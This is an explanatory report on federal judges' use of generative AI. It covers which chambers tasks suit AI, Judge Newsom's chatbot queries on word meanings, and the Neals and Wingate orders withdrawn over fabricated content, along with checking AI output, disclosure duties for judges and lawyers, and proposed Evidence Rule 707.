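| Task | Closest option in the survey | On Dixon and colleagues' list? | Does the caution apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish a speech | Edit documents not filed in cases | No | No |
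| Write a routine scheduling order | Draft filed documents | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Build a chronology from the record | Prepare case timelines | Yes | Only if it replaces reading the record |
| Write a procedural history | Draft filed documents | Not by name | Probably not |
| Suggest questions for a hearing | Prepare questions for a proceeding | No | Probably not |
| Write a first draft of the legal analysis | Draft filed documents | No | Unclear |
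| Recommend an outcome | Inform decisions, or make them | No | Yes, if the judge simply adopts it |

The same survey option covers scheduling orders, procedural histories and full legal analyses. The two judges who said they had used AI to draft filed documents may therefore have used it only for scheduling orders, or to write entire opinions.

The speech is the easy case, because no party's rights depend on it. Hill (2025) explained in *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work* that California's state courts also separate judges' work on cases from their other tasks. Scheduling orders affect the parties, but most follow a form, and a judge can quickly see whether the dates are sensible. One judge in the survey hoped AI would produce "skeleton drafts" from documents chambers used often.

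Rodriguez said that his clerks would spend between 30 minutes and an hour on a chronology that AI produces instantly. The dates are easy to check against the record, but choosing which events to include takes some judgment. If a fired employee complained to a supervisor a week before losing the job, a timeline that left out the complaint could mislead a judge, who could not detect the omission from the timeline alone. One respondent insisted that there was "absolutely no replacement" for reading what the parties submit. A judge who does that reading can use an AI chronology safely enough.

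Bloomberg Law reported in March 2026 that federal judges were increasingly exploring AI for procedural histories, jury instructions and hearing questions. A procedural history records who filed what and how the court ruled, so a clerk can check it against the docket. Jury instructions carry more risk because jurors learn the law from them. Where a court has standard instructions, a judge may only need AI to adapt them to the case. A new kind of claim may have no standard instructions, in which case the AO's warning about novel questions applies.

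Hearing questions influence what a judge thinks about, but the judge asks them aloud. If an AI tool suggests a misguided question, the lawyer can say so and the other side can respond, which removes much of the unfairness that worried Dixon and colleagues. The parties can't respond to a private AI draft before the ruling.

A very optimistic judge in the survey thought AI could be useful for chronologies, short routine orders and "findings of fact". Findings of fact belong much closer to the bottom of the table. In a trial without a jury, the judge's findings record what happened and often whom the judge believed. AI can collect the testimony on each point, but deciding which of two witnesses to believe is adjudication.

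### Asking AI what a word means

Judges can also use AI to inform a decision without having it draft anything. The best-known examples come from Kevin Newsom, a judge on the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. He described them in two concurrences, which are separate opinions by a judge who agrees with the result.

In the first case, James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline and wanted his insurance to cover a claim arising from the work. The policy covered "landscaping" but did not define it. Courts usually give an undefined word its ordinary meaning, and Newsom (2024) spent hours looking for it in dictionaries, but they disagreed on what counted as landscaping. Photographs of the trampoline made him doubt that it qualified, but he could not say why. He then had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. The answer covered changes to land for "aesthetic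 or practical purposes", including paths and fences, which matched his sense of how people use the word.

Newsom did not want to accept the definition just because he agreed with it, so he also asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. The answer was that it could be, but this did not affect the outcome. Snell lost because he had said in his insurance application that he did not install recreational equipment, and Alabama law made the application part of the policy.

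Newsom later thought the general question was the proper one. Asking how people use a word is like consulting a dictionary, whereas asking whether the trampoline counts comes close to asking who should win. He stressed that no judge should get a definition from AI, apply it mechanically to the facts and issue a judgment. Both opinions predate the interim guidance, but his distinction helps show how judges can apply its caution in practice. They can ask AI for material relevant to a question, then reason from that material to the answer themselves.

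The second case, *United States v. Deleon*, concerned the phrase "physically restrained." Rosenbaum (2024), writing for the court, explained that a man had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery that lasted about a minute, apparently without touching him. The sentencing guidelines called for a longer sentence if he had physically restrained anyone, and precedent required the court to say that he had. Newsom agreed that the precedent was binding but thought it was wrong. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the ordinary meaning of the phrase ten times each. The wording varied, partly because chatbots generate answers with some randomness, but all 30 responses centered on bodily force or a physical object or barrier. Rosenbaum reached much the same meaning in her own concurrence by looking up the two words separately.

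The agreement among the 30 answers shows that the three models are consistent, but it is weak evidence of how Americans speak. Newsom found the variation reassuring, because people on the street would also give slightly different answers with a common core. But each model draws on the same training every time, and the companies use much of the same internet text, so the answers are not like those of 30 different people.

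He also took care to publish his questions and the answers, and to treat AI as one aid alongside dictionaries. *Extraordinary Meaning* (2025), an article in a Georgetown law journal, concludes that practical problems still make wide adoption of his method undesirable, but it predicts that more judges will try it and recommends ways to do it well.

### When AI recommends the outcome

With his second trampoline question, Newsom came close to asking for a recommended outcome. A few judges in the survey said AI informed or made their decisions, though no published comment describes asking AI who should win.

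Judges have a reason besides AI errors to keep that decision. *Judge AI* (2026) tested a language model on cases that human judges had decided in earlier experiments, under nearly identical conditions. The model applied precedent competently and followed the law more accurately than the judges had. Its strict approach closely matched that of a group of students, and few people would want those students as judges. The human judges may have made mistakes, or they may have seen something in the cases that a strict reading missed. The experiment cannot show which, because the answer depends on what a good judge should do when the circumstances seem to call for a different result from the one the law supports.

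Judges' authority is a stronger argument for the AO's caution than accuracy, because the accuracy argument would weaken as models improved. The law gives the power to decide cases to judges, who must answer for their rulings and whom the parties can address directly. A party who loses is entitled to a decision from a judge, even if a model would have reached the same result.

Conrad's summary does not forbid a judge from asking AI for a recommendation, thinking it over and agreeing. But a judge who asks before forming a view may find it hard to tell afterward how much of the agreement was independent. Forming a tentative view and writing down the reasons before asking would give the judge something to compare with the recommendation.

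## Checking AI output and answering for errors

A judge who does not delegate the decision to AI can still issue an order that contains something AI invented. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (AO), the interim guidance recommends that users "review and independently verify" everything AI generates, and it reminds everyone who uses AI or approves its use, judges included, that they remain accountable for whatever it helps produce.

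The AO recommended checking AI output but only reminded people of their accountability, which implies that they already had it. A judge could ignore the advice on checking without breaking a rule but would still have to answer for the result. What accountability means for people who approve the use of AI is less clear. They clearly include a judge who lets a clerk use CoCounsel. They may also include a technology manager who certified the product as secure, but it would be odd to hold that manager responsible for the clerk's failure to read a case.

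The word "independently" presumably rules out asking the same chatbot whether its cases are real, since a chatbot that generates a fake case may also wrongly confirm that it is real.

### What it takes to verify a citation

Suppose an AI memo cites a 2015 decision, quotes a sentence from it, and reports that the court let an employee's suit go to trial. A clerk has to confirm that the decision exists, that it contains the sentence, that the court ruled as described, and that the decision is still good law. Software can do some of this work. The table also includes a check on the facts of the case, which matter as much as the law in a judge's order.

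| Check | What a person does | What a citation checker covers |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists | Looks up the citation and compares the names, court and year | Most of it, though a fake name attached to a real volume and page may get through |
| The quotation is in it | Finds the words in the opinion | Some products compare quotations with the source |
| The holding is as described | Reads the relevant part of the opinion | Very little |
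| It is still good law | Reads later decisions that criticize or overrule it | Flags them, but a person must decide whether they affect the point |
| The facts match the record | Compares names, dates and statements with the filings | Usually nothing |

Citation checkers may themselves use AI. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues that Westlaw's AI summary of a case's negative treatment was useful. Such a summary is a reasonable way to find the later decisions, but a clerk still has to read them.

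### Judge Neals's opinion

On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in CorMedix, a pharmaceutical company. On July 22, a defense lawyer wrote to the court to point out errors in the opinion, which Grassley (2025) listed in a letter asking Neals for an explanation. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that nobody had alleged they made, including one that the company had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". Inventing a company's statement is a serious mistake in a securities case, which typically depends on whether the company misled its investors.

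The opinion also attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them, and said courts had denied motions to dismiss that they had granted. Those misstated outcomes made the precedents look more favorable to Neals's ruling. The letter lists no invented cases among the errors, so a clerk who checked only that each case existed might have found nothing wrong.

Neals (2025) explained in a letter of October 20 that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. The chambers policy prohibited using generative AI to research or draft opinions and orders, but Neals had communicated the policy only orally. The intern's law school also prohibited such use. Every draft was supposed to go through several levels of review, including a citation check, but someone had put an early draft on the docket, the court's official record of the case,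 before that review.

Neals withdrew the opinion on July 23 and issued a new one on August 19 that reached the same result. Grassley objected that the new opinion did not mention the old one. Neals pointed to a footnote acknowledging that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". The sentence he quoted did not mention AI or the errors.

He then put his ban in writing for all clerks and interns, pending formal policies from the AO, and strengthened the review of drafts. He distinguished generative AI used for drafting from ordinary research tools, where some AI is unavoidable. For example, his citation checker uses AI, and his clerks have instructions to verify its results.

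Neals called the episode "unforeseeable", which is hard to accept because he had already banned what the intern did. He also wrote that the quick withdrawal had avoided irreparable harm. That may be true for the parties, but the opinion had been public for more than three weeks. According to Above the Law's *Federal Judge Pulls Opinion With Fake Quotes* (2025), shareholders suing another company, Outlook Therapeutics, had already cited it to support their case.

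### Judge Wingate's order

On July 20, 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order that stopped the state from enforcing parts of a law against diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools. According to a second letter from Grassley (2025), the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not in the case, misquoted the law, and relied on written declarations from four people who appeared nowhere in the record. It also cited a case that does not exist, according to Our Tupelo's *US Senate Chairman Grassley asks federal judge in Mississippi to explain*.

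Both sides noticed the mistakes, Magnolia Tribune reported, and the state consulted the plaintiffs before asking the court on July 22 to correct them. The next day, Wingate replaced the order with one that carried the original date and removed the first version from public view. He refused the state's request to restore the first version and explain what had happened. On August 1 he called the errors "clerical" and wrote that no further explanation was warranted.

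Wingate (2025) explained the error on October 21. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket. As in New Jersey, an early draft had gone onto the docket without the usual review and citation check. Wingate did not mention any chambers policy on AI from before or after the error.

He explained that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information rather than an error in the core legal reasoning. That distinction doesn't work well here, because the case was about whether the state could enforce a particular law, and the order misquoted that law.

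Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him. Staff must also print all cited cases from Westlaw and attach them to the final draft. Printing the cases would expose an invented one and make quotations easy to check. It would not reveal an invented witness or party, so the second clerk also has to compare the draft with the filings.

### What failed in both chambers

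The two judges' accounts of the failure use almost identical wording in places. Each wrote that the order was an early draft that "should have never been docketed". The accounts may well be accurate, but the shared wording suggests that the judges or their advisers worked from a common text, so the letters are not fully independent evidence.

Neither judge explained who had posted the draft or whether he had read it first. Former federal judge Shira Scheindlin said in the ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled, withdrawn* that she had reviewed each of her clerks' drafts very carefully and often edited them heavily.

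If the judges' letters are accurate, advice to verify AI output would have added little, because both chambers already required more checking than the AO recommended. They lacked a reliable way to keep an unchecked draft off the docket. Neither judge described a new rule on who may post an order, although a simple one would require the judge's express approval of the final version.

Magistrate Judge Allison Goddard requires staff to run every draft order through a citation checker. That rule would probably have caught the nonexistent case Wingate cited, but it would probably have missed his four absent witnesses and the statements that Neals's opinion attributed to the defendants.

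The errors came to light shortly before the interim guidance went out:

| Date in 2025 | Neals | Wingate | AO and Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | | | The AO's director sets up the AI Task Force |
| June 30 | Opinion issued | | |
| July 20 | | Order issued | |
| July 22 | Defense lawyer reports errors | State asks for corrections | |
| July 23 | Opinion withdrawn | Order replaced | |
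| July 31 | | | Interim guidance goes to all courts |
| August 1 | | Judge declines to explain | |
| August 19 | New opinion issued | | |
| October 6 | | | Senator Grassley writes to both judges |
| October 20–21 | Judge acknowledges AI use | Judge acknowledges AI use | The AO's director forwards the letters |

The guidance came eight days after the withdrawals, but there is no public evidence that the errors prompted it or changed its text. Neither judge had disregarded the guidance, because it did not yet exist when the drafts went out.

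### Duties that already applied

Judges did not need an AI rule to know not to cite invented material. The Code of Conduct for United States Judges calls on them to maintain professional competence in the law and perform their duties diligently. In Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*, Bruce Green, a legal ethics professor at Fordham, said that issuing an opinion with nonexistent decisions or untrue facts is neither competent nor diligent, whether or not AI was the cause.

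The Code also says that a judge should take appropriate action on reliable information that an employee probably broke the separate code for judicial employees. Both judges told the AO that they had taken appropriate action but did not describe it. But correcting the employee does not end the judge's responsibility. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, the senator argued that judges put their names on their orders and, like a lawyer who files a bad brief, cannot shift the blame to their staff. This is also the most natural reading of the guidance's reminder about accountability. On that reading, Neals was accountable for his opinion even though he had not approved the intern's use of ChatGPT.

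The employees' code is stricter on confidentiality than the judges' code. Judges should not disclose or use nonpublic information for purposes unrelated to their official duties. A judge who uploads a sealed motion to a chatbot for a summary is arguably doing official work, so that canon does not clearly forbid it, although the order sealing the document might. Employees, including interns, should never disclose confidential information except as their duties require, and it is hard to argue that a clerk's duties require using ChatGPT. Neals and Wingate both told the Senate that staff had not entered any nonpublic information.

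The Committee on Codes of Conduct, which interprets these codes, does not appear to have published an opinion on AI by April 2026. Its official list of opinions dates from 2019, before modern chatbots. A newer opinion, No. 118 from February 2026, concerned what judges may say in public, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Judges Have ‘Limits’ On Speaking About Legal Issues* (2026). The committee also answers hundreds of questions privately every few months, so it may have advised individual judges on AI without other judges knowing.

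In December 2025, the Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board issued *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, general guidance that any of the state's judges can read. Pennsylvania's rules also allow a judge's compliance with such guidance to be considered when deciding whether to impose discipline. Federal judges had no comparable published advice on AI from the committee.

### Complaints and appeals

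Green thought discipline for a single AI error was unlikely, and Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami, described the judicial code as "largely aspirational". She also told Law360 that the public might never learn what had happened, because lawyers must explain such mistakes to judges but cannot demand explanations from them. Both judges explained within weeks, but only after the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee had written to them.

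The misconduct process is poorly suited to these errors because chief judges dismiss complaints that are really objections to a ruling. A complaint that a judge let unchecked drafts reach the docket is less likely to be dismissed because it concerns how the judge runs the office. The chief judge can still close the matter if the judge has already taken suitable corrective steps, as Neals and Wingate both said they had.

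The Ninth Circuit Judicial Council's order *In re Complaint of Judicial Misconduct* omits the names of the judge and the person who complained, as the rules require. A chief judge could therefore dismiss a complaint about AI without the public learning which judge it concerned.

The strongest known consequence came through an appeal, 15 months after the first order. On October 22, 2026, a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, vacated Wingate's preliminary injunction against the diversity law and ordered the case reassigned (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). Reassignment is not formal discipline, and appeals courts also use it for other problems. The Fifth Circuit had removed Wingate from a different case in 2016 because he was taking too long to rule, according to Law360.

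The Neals and Wingate orders remain the best-documented AI errors by federal judges, but there may be others. In both cases lawyers compared the order with the record and reported the errors. A person without a lawyer may not know how to do that, and lawyers may be reluctant to accuse a judge who will rule on their next motion. A lack of reported errors is therefore weak evidence that judges and their staff are checking AI output well.

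### Whether checking cancels the time saved

In more than a dozen comments in the Northwestern survey, respondents mentioned the need to check AI's output. One judge's single rule for chambers was that staff independently verify all information from AI. Another told clerks that AI "is never to be trusted and always must be verified". Optimists and skeptics both called for checking. One optimist thought AI could be enormously helpful but regularly produced fiction. Few respondents described how they checked, and one predicted that some judges would not bother and would end up embarrassed.

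AI may not save people time if they have to check everything it produces. One neutral judge found the idea of AI summaries intriguing but did not want to waste time on a tool that was not reliably accurate. The clerk whose AI memo cited 11 cases, 10 of them fake, lost nothing because she had already written her own memo. Otherwise, after spending a few minutes looking up the citations, she would have had one real case and most of the research still to do.

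The objection is much weaker for tasks where the answer is hard to find but easy to check. A clerk who asks AI where a witness discussed a contract in a 300-page transcript can turn to the page and read it. Chronologies can be checked the same way. Judge Xavier Rodriguez estimates that one takes a clerk 30 minutes to an hour to prepare. If the AI version has 20 entries with page references and each takes a minute to check, the clerk saves 10 to 40 minutes, less any time spent looking for missing events.

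A summary that replaces reading is much harder to check. The clerk would have to read all 300 pages of the same transcript to be sure that a summary left out nothing important. A partial check is still worthwhile. Comparing the names in the summary with the transcript's list of witnesses would have exposed the invented witness that one judge had heard about, though it would not show whether the summary described the real witnesses' testimony fairly.

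Careful chambers already checked their clerks' drafts, so only part of the checking is extra work created by AI. But those reviewers were looking for human mistakes, such as a wrong page number or an overstated holding. ABA Journal quoted one observer who had never heard of a judge or clerk making up a case name or a quotation. Reviewers who assume that every quotation has a real source need to change how they read.

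If the person using AI doesn't check its output, someone else may have to. Judges know this from lawyers' filings. In Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, a judge in Laredo, Texas, complained that one of the busiest dockets in the country left few resources for "ferreting out erroneous AI citations". When the error is in a judge's order, the parties pay their lawyers to find it.

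Some chambers use AI to check court filings. One judge's clerks "AI check" lawyers' briefs, and another judge, who was very concerned about AI, was considering using it to confirm that cited cases were real. This is one of the safer uses because a false alarm takes only a lookup to resolve, but a clean result does not prove that a brief is sound.

The advice to verify "all" output is sensible for anything that goes into an order, but excessive if it means checking every use equally closely. One judge, describing AI use outside work, always verified an answer "if it's important". A similar approach in chambers would allow a quick look at a speech outline but require a full check of a legal argument.

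Better tools will make checking faster but may also make people less likely to do it. A clerk checking a memo in which 10 of the 11 cases are fake will discover the problem after two or three lookups. If only one were fake, a busy clerk might check the first five, find them all real, and stop.

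## Disclosing AI use: judges and lawyers compared

A judge can verify every citation in an order without telling anyone that AI found the cases. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (AO), the interim guidance recommends that people who use AI consider whether and to whom to disclose it, and whether disclosure would be consistent with their other obligations.

The AO's summary lists those obligations as ethics, local rules, practices, professional duties, confidentiality and "protecting the integrity of the Judiciary". Confidentiality is a reason to disclose less, and the others could favor either more or less disclosure. The summary does not name fairness to the parties, the most obvious reason to disclose more, though ethics or integrity may cover it.

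Judges had heard less guarded advice four months earlier, in March 2025, when four of the six people who wrote the Sedona guidelines, including Judges Xavier Rodriguez and Allison Goddard, discussed them in a webinar. According to a summary in the newsletter of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the broad takeaway was that judges need to be "cautious and transparent" in how they use AI.

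### Who might need to know

Suppose a law clerk uses CoCounsel to find cases for a memo and to summarize a sealed motion. Whether the clerk should disclose this may depend on who would be told: the judge, the court's administration, the parties or the public.

The judge has the strongest claim to know whether staff used AI. The judge is responsible for the order, so he or she needs to decide how closely to check the memo. Confidentiality is no obstacle, because the judge is already allowed to read the motion. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues that staff could use AI only with "disclosure and permission", and Goddard has a similar disclosure rule.

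To manage contracts and security, the court's administration has to know which AI tools people use, what kinds of documents they upload, and whether anything has leaked. It does not need to know which way the judge is leaning, so courts could collect this information by product, without case names.

How much disclosure matters to the parties depends largely on what the AI contributed. If CoCounsel leads the clerk to a real case and the judge cites it, the losing side can read the case and dispute it on appeal, so few lawyers would care how the clerk found it. But if the judge asks a chatbot how a factory machine usually fails and the answer affects the ruling, the manufacturer might be able to show that the answer is wrong only if it hears about it before the judge rules. The rules of evidence already let a party ask to be heard when a judge accepts a fact without proof because it is beyond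 reasonable dispute, and a chatbot's answer is usually much less certain than such a fact.

The sealed motion is a reason for caution. Telling a codefendant's lawyer that AI had summarized it could reveal that the motion exists.

The public rarely needs a notice about AI use in each case. A judge could post a general description of how chambers uses AI, next to the standing orders for lawyers, without revealing anything about a pending decision. Judge Kevin Newsom went further and published his questions and the chatbots' answers, which made sense because they were part of his reasoning.

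Amy Cyphert, a law professor at West Virginia University, told Axios that AI could undermine public confidence in the judiciary, which is already at a historic low. Concealing AI use carries a greater risk than disclosing it if an error later exposes it, though some judges may keep quiet because a notice could make people distrust a sound ruling. The public learned how AI had contributed to the Neals and Wingate orders only from the judges' letters to a senator.

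### What courts asked of lawyers

In May 2023, Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued what lawyers generally regard as the first standing order on generative AI. News had just spread that lawyers in New York had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented. Starr required everyone appearing before him to file a certificate at the start of a case promising either that generative AI would not draft any part of their filings or that a person would check whatever it drafted against print reporters or traditional legal databases. He reasoned that these systems make things up and, unlike lawyers, have sworn no oath.

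Lawyers signed the certificate before writing most of their filings, so it was more a promise to check than a disclosure about any particular brief. Later orders often asked lawyers to disclose their AI use. By August 2025 there were enough of these orders that *AI in the courts* (Ehrlich, 2025) treated disclosure requirements as one of five main categories of judicial writing about AI.

Some orders cover "AI" and others only generative AI, according to JD Supra's *Court Mandated AI Disclosures*, which advises lawyers to check the individual judge's requirements before filing. The table shows how the wording could affect a lawyer who uses Westlaw's AI to find cases but writes the brief without AI. The last column is an interpretation.

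| Order or proposal | What the filer must state | Does AI research alone count? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Starr, Texas, 2023 | AI will draft nothing, or a person will check what it drafts | No |
| Judge Michael Baylson, Pennsylvania, 2023 | That AI helped prepare the filing, if it did so in any way, and that every citation is accurate | Yes |
| Fifth Circuit proposal, 2023 (not adopted) | AI drafted nothing, or a person reviewed and approved what it generated | Probably not |
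| Judge Nina Wang, Colorado, 2025 | Whether the filer used generative AI to draft the filing | Probably not |

Read literally, Baylson's order could also cover a spelling checker.

A lawyer with no standing order to follow must still make a reasonable inquiry before signing a filing, under Rule 11. A lawyer who cites cases from ChatGPT without reading them has not done so. But the rule does not require lawyers to say how they did their research, so one who checks everything can use AI without disclosing it.

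Unlike judges, lawyers have clients, and they may also have to tell those clients about their use of AI. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512*, which gives ethics advice on generative AI, considers when lawyers must disclose that they use it.

Penalties for false citations vary widely. In June 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi called off a civil trial and penalized four lawyers after both sides relied on decisions that AI had made up. The next month, Chief Judge Hala Jarbou in Michigan accused the government of citing a case that AI had probably invented, but only warned it not to cite nonexistent cases again. Axios reported both incidents and cited researcher Damien Charlotin's count of more than 1,700 cases in which generative AI had hallucinated. The AO collects figures on sanctions against lawyers only in bankruptcy cases, where a statute requires it to publish them.

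### The Fifth Circuit's decision

In November 2023, the Fifth Circuit proposed a certificate on AI use for lawyers and people representing themselves. According to King & Spalding's *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024), it would have required a review of all AI-generated text, "including all citations and legal analysis".

Most objections concerned whether the rule was needed and how it was worded. Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024) reported that a federal judge in Texas had commented, along with more than a dozen lawyers. Some commenters feared that the rule would discourage useful work with AI. One comment in the Fifth Circuit's published compilation (2024) had the subject line "5th Cir bans GenAI", although the proposal allowed lawyers to use AI if a person reviewed the result. Lawyers who misread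 the rule that way might well have avoided AI altogether.

The court dropped the proposal in June 2024. In its notice, quoted by Bloomberg Law, the court reminded lawyers and parties that the rules already required them to check their filings, and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse a sanctionable offense. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, called the decision a "wise choice" in Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*. Maura Grossman, who later helped write the Sedona guidelines for judges, also agreed with it.

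Many judges adopted disclosure orders anyway, so by April 2026 a lawyer's duty to disclose depended largely on which judge had the case.

None of these rules applies to judges, and the Fifth Circuit's proposal would not have either. A judge who requires lawyers to file a certificate about AI use with every brief has no duty to attach one to an order.

### Whether this is a double standard

In its 2026 blog post *Judges Use AI, Lawyers Get Sanctioned*, the legal technology company Vaquill AI asks whether judges are applying a double standard. It notes that courts sanction lawyers for filing unverified work and for not being candid afterward. Lawyers and judges may both generally use AI, so the complaint of a double standard is weak if it concerns use alone.

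The comparison with lawyers is stronger when it concerns disclosure. A party cannot challenge a judge's method without knowing that the judge used it. If a judge relies on a chatbot's summary that leaves out helpful testimony, the party may see only that the judge was unpersuaded, and may assume that the judge read the testimony and gave it little weight. The opposing lawyer may have had to certify how AI contributed to even a short motion.

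A judge's mistake can also do more damage than a lawyer's because a ruling can set precedent, as Schlegel argues in *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem*. This applies most to appeals courts like his own. A federal district judge's opinion does not bind other judges, though lawyers may cite it, as they cited Judge Neals's opinion.

This argument leaves open which uses a judge should disclose. A notice on every order that "AI may have assisted" would soon mean little, because research databases have AI built in. A detailed notice might lead parties to litigate over the judge's prompts. Parties also don't normally learn which clerk researched a case, or how well. Anyone who wants a special rule for AI has to explain why a poor AI summary is worse than a clerk's poor summary. The best answer may be that a clerk is under the judge's supervision and a duty of confidentiality, while an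 AI company may be under neither.

The usual defense of having different disclosure rules for judges and lawyers is that a judge gives reasons, which the losing side can challenge on appeal whatever tool produced them. If an order cites an invented case or misreads a statute, the appeals court can correct it without knowing whether the mistake came from ChatGPT or a clerk. A lawyer's brief is one side's attempt to persuade the judge, who needs to be able to rely on its citations.

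An appeal works well for errors that are visible in the written ruling, but much less well for an influence the judge never mentions. Appeals courts usually defer to a trial judge's findings of fact and discretionary decisions, such as whether to allow more time for gathering evidence. Some orders give only a sentence of explanation. Many parties cannot afford an appeal or must wait until the case ends to bring one.

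Confidentiality is the other defense. Judges and clerks need to be able to test bad ideas in private, and courts do not ordinarily release their drafts and memos. Having to publish every question put to an AI tool would expose the same kind of thinking. However, this does not justify silence about whether chambers uses AI, since disclosing a general policy reveals nobody's deliberations. A judge who types tentative views into a personal chatbot account has already shared them with an outside company, which makes it harder to object that disclosure would invade the privacy of chambers.

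The charge of a double standard is fair for some judges and some uses. Where no standing order applies, neither judges nor lawyers ordinarily have to disclose their use of AI. The treatment is unequal when a judge requires disclosure from lawyers but doesn't disclose their own use. Even then, a judge has good reason not to disclose every search. The case for telling the parties is strongest when AI supplies a fact or argument that might affect the ruling and that they haven't had a chance to answer.

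### Proposed Evidence Rule 707

Proposed Rule 707 concerns evidence that a party offers at trial. The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by someone who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. If an expert witness gave the same opinion, the party offering it would have to show that the method was reliable, and Rule 707 would require a similar showing when there is no expert.

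Proposed Rule 707 is easy to confuse with rules on judges' own use of AI, because the same institutions and people deal with both. The AO's letter to the Senate described Rule 707 a page after the interim guidance, and the Judicial Conference oversees work on both. The New York City Bar Association contributed to the Northwestern survey and also commented on the proposed rule.

By April 2026, the public comment period on proposed Rule 707 had closed, and the advisory committee was about to decide what to do next. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* called the rule the most prominent of a dozen proposed changes to the federal rules. Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar said parties were already using machine-generated evidence, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters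 thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

On May 7 the committee declined to advance the rule. It favored redrafting the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" and ordinarily require an expert to explain the system. The redraft would also require the party offering AI evidence to give the other side notice and a fair opportunity to respond. Fairness is also the main reason for judges to disclose AI's contribution to a ruling, but the redraft would not require them to do so.

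Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of Federal Rule of Evidence 707 was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned to consult technology experts that fall about Rule 707 and a possible rule on deepfakes, which are recordings or images fabricated with AI. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the deepfake panel that opened the committee's October 15 meeting in Boston. One speaker was V.S. Subrahmanian, who had co-led the Northwestern survey of judges. In a separate Federal Judicial Center survey, only 15 of the 931 judges who responded had seen a party challenge a recording or photograph as a deepfake. By late 2026, according to Law360, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.
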